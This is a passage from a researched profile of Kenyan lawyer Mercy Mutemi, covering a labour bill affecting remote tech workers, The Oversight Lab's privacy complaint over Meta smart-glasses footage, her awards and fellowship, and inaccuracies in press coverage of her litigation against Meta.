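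- Kimani Ichung'wah, the National Assembly's Majority Leader, says Clause 10 redefines "employee" and "employer" to recognise remote workers, including those in outsourcing. He argued in Capital FM's *Parliament Proposes Law to Recognise Remote Workers* (2026) that the current act assumes a letter of appointment and a physical workplace.
- Cheruiyot says Kenyan labour law would still apply to employment disputes, according to The Standard's *Fury erupts over Bill silencing tech workers' rights*.

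These descriptions are compatible. Naming the outsourcing company as the employer would give remote workers someone to hold responsible, but would also make it harder for them to hold the client liable. That would undermine Mutemi's main argument about outsourcing in future cases. The Lab's claim that the bill gives technology companies "immunity" needs qualifying, however, because workers could apparently still sue the local firm.

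The workers' reading of Clause 10 also fits badly with Ruto's promise to Sama that "we have changed the law, so nobody will take you to court again", because it would leave Sama as the only company they could sue. The promise was also premature, since the workers date it to December 2024 and the Senate did not reach the bill's third reading until 7 August 2025, according to *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024*, a page on the parliamentary tracking site Mzalendo. Ruto may have meant a separate bill with the same name, which Mzalendo records him signing on 11 December 2024.

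Thirty-five technology workers, including content moderators and ride-hailing drivers, challenged the Senate's bill in the High Court with the Lab's support. They said the Senate had ignored their submissions and failed to consult the public properly. Justice Bahati Mwamuye dismissed the case as "premature, speculative, and legally unsustainable", according to *Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill* (Lawi, 2026). He reasoned that the bill was not yet law, that the National Assembly could still change or reject it, and that the workers could put their views to its members.

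The Lab lost, but the judge did not decide whether Clause 10 was constitutional, and he said the court would remain available if a violation occurred. The bill then went to the National Assembly, where labour leaders asked for changes to clauses 10, 11 and 12, according to The Standard's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*.

### The Oversight Lab

The Lab's founding date is uncertain, but it was active by September 2025, when Mutura described it as an organisation that challenges the exploitation of workers by big technology companies. Mutemi, its executive director, says it uses strategic litigation, meaning cases chosen to change law or policy as well as to help the people involved. She told Radio Generation that it targets "structural and systemic problems" in how AI companies operate in Africa.

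It is not clear who funds the Lab, how many people work there, or exactly how it relates to Nzili & Sumbi. Business Daily gave Mutemi both titles in October 2026, and the two organisations' aims overlap heavily, since the firm also represents people harmed by technology. The most visible difference is that the Lab campaigns and brings complaints in its own name, while the firm acts for clients. This difference is less clear in the case about the bill. Mutura says the workers filed it with the Lab's support, Lawi lists the Lab as a petitioner, and the Lab says in a statement republished by BAKE that it filed the case with the Africa Tech Workers Movement.

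The Lab's best-documented work outside court concerns the smart glasses. On 6 March 2026 it asked the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, Kenya's privacy regulator, to investigate. TechCabal reports that the Lab wanted to know whether people in the footage had agreed to let Meta train AI on it, whether the companies had sent the data across borders, and whether they had assessed the privacy risks first. It also raised the danger of secret recording. The Lab said some labellers were willing to give evidence anonymously, and asked the regulator to finish within 90 days.

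On 31 March the regulator confirmed that it had "already commenced investigations" and promised to publish its findings (Tongola, 2026, *Data Protection Commission launches probe into Ray-Ban Meta glasses*). More than 150 organisations and individuals had signed a letter supporting the Lab's request. HapaKenya (2026) says the investigation followed that request but calls it "suo moto", meaning the regulator formally acted on its own initiative. The Lab probably deserves some of the credit, though the Swedish reports had already put the issue in the news. It is unclear whether the regulator met the 90-day deadline.

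## What recognition has Mutemi received, and for what?

Between 2022 and 2025, Mutemi won a legal technology award, was named on two lists of promising people, and received a fellowship. The organisations that explained their choice mostly praised the cases she had brought and the people she represented. No court had issued a final judgment against Meta when she received these recognitions.

### Two Kenyan honours

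Mutemi's earliest recognition was Tech Lawyer of the Year 2022 at the Africa Legal Tech and Innovation Awards, run by Lawyers Hub, a Kenyan organisation that works on law and technology. The source for her win is the University of Nairobi, not Lawyers Hub, and the university did not explain why she won.

The rules for 2022 are also unclear, but earlier rules give some idea of how Lawyers Hub chooses winners. In 2021 anyone could nominate a person serving Africa for work done in the 11 months before the deadline, according to VC4A's *Africa Legal Innovation Awards 2021* (2021). The organisers shortlisted applications based on their content, according to fundsforNGOs (2021). In 2020 a panel of specialists in law, technology and entrepreneurship judged eight categories. It considered both the number of applications and their content, according to VC4A's *Africa Law Tech Awards 2020* (2020).

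If the 2022 awards worked similarly, Mutemi's win reflects the opinion of people who knew her field. But they would have relied heavily on what her nominators told them, and having many nominators may have helped her.

The 2021 deadline was 26 November. If the 2022 deadline was similar, the judges could have considered Daniel Motaung's case, which Mutemi filed that May, but not the Ethiopian petition, which she filed in mid-December. Motaung's case had drawn international attention, so it may well have counted in her favour. But it had not yet produced a ruling on whether a Kenyan court could try Meta, and her challenge to the cybercrimes law had failed in the High Court and was awaiting appeal.

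Business Daily put Mutemi on its Top 40 Under 40 Women list on 28 February 2023. The newspaper's editor, Diani Mwango, explained the selection in Capital FM's *Kenya’s Top 40 Under 40 Women Finalists of 2023 Honoured* (2023). The newspaper judged 1,000 nominees on how they had used their position to bring lasting change to their community, what was unusual about their work, and how much they had done to help other women advance. Mwango said jobs and degrees also counted but were not enough. All 40 women received a trophy at a gala dinner.

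These criteria fit a lawyer who represents badly treated workers, but it is hard to tell how much the Meta cases mattered, because the university's summary of Mutemi's entry does not mention Meta. The summary covers her ambition to run a practice, the course that got her interested in social media, and the Lawyers Hub award.

Business Daily certainly knew about the litigation, because it had reported on 6 February that Meta had failed to stop Motaung's case. Reuters reported Meta's appeal on 21 February. Both reports are listed in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta Sama lawsuit re poor working conditions human trafficking Kenya*. Mutemi did not file the larger moderators' case until March, so it cannot have influenced Business Daily's list.

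### TIME100 Next

The American magazine TIME published its 2023 TIME100 Next list on 13 September (Fox Sports Radio New Jersey, 2023). The list honours 100 people in five categories: artists, phenoms, innovators, leaders and advocates (MIT Media Lab, *David Sengeh named to 2023 TIME100 Next List*, 2023). TIME (2023) describes them as "emerging leaders", so the list partly recognises what they are expected to do next.

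Of Mutemi's four recognitions, her place on the TIME100 Next 2023 list has the clearest connection to the Meta cases. Perrigo (2023) called her a "fearless lawyer" with a vital role in three cases that could fundamentally change how Meta does business. He noted that all three were still going through the courts.

The one success he mentioned was a judge's recent decision that Kenya had jurisdiction to hear a case against Meta. A judge had decided this in the moderators' case, but the courts had not yet settled jurisdiction in the other two. In the Ethiopian case, the petitioners had only received permission to serve papers on Meta, according to the legal blog Conflict of Laws.

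Perrigo's entry leaves out the June order that provisionally treated Meta as the moderators' main employer, arguably Mutemi's biggest win of the year. Overall, the entry does not exaggerate her results, but readers could easily assume that the jurisdiction ruling covered all three cases.

The entry is still a tribute rather than an independent assessment. TIME often asks admirers to write about the people on the list. In the same edition, for example, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote about Mira Murati of OpenAI, a company in which Microsoft had invested heavily.

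Perrigo is a journalist with no such business interest, but he wrote TIME's February 2022 investigation of Facebook moderation in Nairobi, and Motaung probably found his lawyers through that article.

It is less clear how TIME chooses names, or whether Perrigo suggested Mutemi's. He seems to have had some part in a later edition. The Standard's *Coder who turned civic frustration into global recognition* reports that in 2025 he phoned Rose Njeri, a Kenyan software developer, to tell her that TIME was considering her.

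### The Ford Global Fellowship

The Ford Foundation (2025), an American charity that funds work against inequality, named Mutemi one of 30 new Global Fellows on 2 April 2025. The programme began in 2020 with $50 million to spend over ten years, and already had 127 fellows. Mutemi was the only Kenyan in her year, according to the foundation's *Meet the 2025 class of Ford Global Fellows!* (2025).

Each fellow receives individual coaching and an unrestricted $25,000 stipend. According to the Ford Foundation's *About the Fellowship*, Mutemi's group was due to run from early 2025 to mid-2026. Fellows commit to three week-long gatherings, monthly online meetings and another four to six hours of activities a month, including a personal learning plan. Afterwards they stay in a network of former fellows. The stipend goes to Mutemi personally, so it is not evidence of who funds The Oversight Lab.

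Ford describes a more thorough selection process than the other three organisations. Applicants must first be nominated by someone Ford has chosen as a nominator. Regional staff check the nominations, invite some candidates to apply and interview a smaller group online. Those who get through have a second interview with a global panel and must provide two references.

The Ford Foundation looks for mid-career people who work on the root causes of inequality and are "relatively under-resourced and under-networked". It prefers people who have not held other fellowships, but it does not exclude award winners. Mutemi was a slightly odd choice by these criteria because TIME had already brought her international attention. That recognition apparently did not hurt her chances, since Ford mentions both 2023 lists in its profile of her. Ford may have thought she still lacked money and contacts, because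 a magazine entry does not bring a small Nairobi firm much of either.

The Ford Foundation says in its profile that Mutemi seeks "restorative and retributive justice" for people harmed by technology, which means repairing the damage and holding those responsible to account. It also mentions her work for the content moderators and correctly describes their lawsuit as unfinished. The High Court allowed the Ethiopian petition to proceed the day after Ford named its fellows, so that ruling cannot have affected Ford's choice.

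### How the press portrays Mutemi

In early 2023, the university's summary of the Business Daily list presented Mutemi as a young professional who had found an unusual speciality. TIME's entry that September was almost entirely about her fight with Meta. A year later, an interview with Cockerell for the online magazine Coda Story presented her as a political critic of the technology industry.

Mutemi has described outsourced AI work as a new form of colonialism. When Cockerell asked her about this, she said that Kenyans train algorithms for some of the world's largest companies but do not learn to build AI themselves, because the companies break the work into small labelling tasks. She also objected that little of the value returns to Kenya.

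Her main example was ChatGPT. She said that Kenyan labellers had to repeatedly read and tag descriptions of sexual violence so that the system could learn to recognise such material. She said young Kenyans "got nothing from it", which is an overstatement because the workers were paid. Her complaint about missing skills is stronger, because labelling sentences does not teach someone to design a model.

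Cockerell also asked Mutemi about the companies' argument that these jobs lift people out of poverty. Mutemi replied that a worker whose mental health collapses may be unable to work again, that everyone who depends on that person's income then suffers, and that relatives may have to provide care. This is a good answer to the claim that any job is better than none, but how widely it applies depends on how many workers become seriously ill and for how long. The interview does not include those figures.

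Cockerell covered Meta's side only briefly, noting its view that claims against it belong in American courts. Neither Coda Story nor TIME quoted a critic of Mutemi, but she told Cockerell that hers was "not a popular case to take", because many Kenyans do not want to believe that the country gains little from its deals with technology companies.

Business Daily featured Mutemi again in October 2026, in a long interview whose headline calls her "the bold lawyer taking on big tech companies". Like the 2023 list, the interview presents her partly as a business founder, beginning with her decision to start her own firm, but the headline now mentions her opponents.

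"Fearless" and "bold" both describe Mutemi's willingness to take on a much larger opponent. That is a fair reason to admire a lawyer, however her cases end. But the words tell readers little about the quality of her legal arguments, which the courts have sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected.

### Mistakes in the profiles

Mutemi was on the TIME100 Next list in 2023. Cockerell mistakenly wrote that she had made that year's "TIME 100 list", which is a separate list for people at the height of their influence. The only Kenyan on the 2023 TIME 100 was the environmentalist Wanjira Mathai, according to Citizen Digital's *Wanjira Mathai* (2023). Kenyans.co.ke's *Software Developer Rose Njeri Recognised in TIME100 Next 2025 After Activism Exploits* (2025) correctly names Mutemi among the earlier Kenyans on TIME100 Next and counts Njeri as the sixth.

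Coda Story also corrected its account of the Court of Appeal's September 2024 ruling, which was about the former moderators. It had originally connected the ruling to the two Ethiopians' case. The cases are easy to confuse because Mutemi leads both and Meta made similar objections in each.

A more serious problem is Foxglove's claim that Mutemi has "successfully litigated" cases to hold social media platforms accountable for abuses against workers in Kenya. This is accurate only for the early rulings, since no court has held Meta liable. Foxglove is Mutemi's partner in the litigation, so it has an interest in presenting it well.

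The re:publica speaker biography has a similar weakness. It describes her clients as moderators who "suffered mental health harm" from their work, an allegation the labour court has not yet ruled on.

Profiles also differ on how many cases she has. TIME counted three against Meta, two of them for moderators. In May 2024 re:publica listed three labour cases for Facebook and TikTok moderators, plus the one about Facebook's algorithm. Re:publica's extra case probably concerns TikTok, so both counts could be right.
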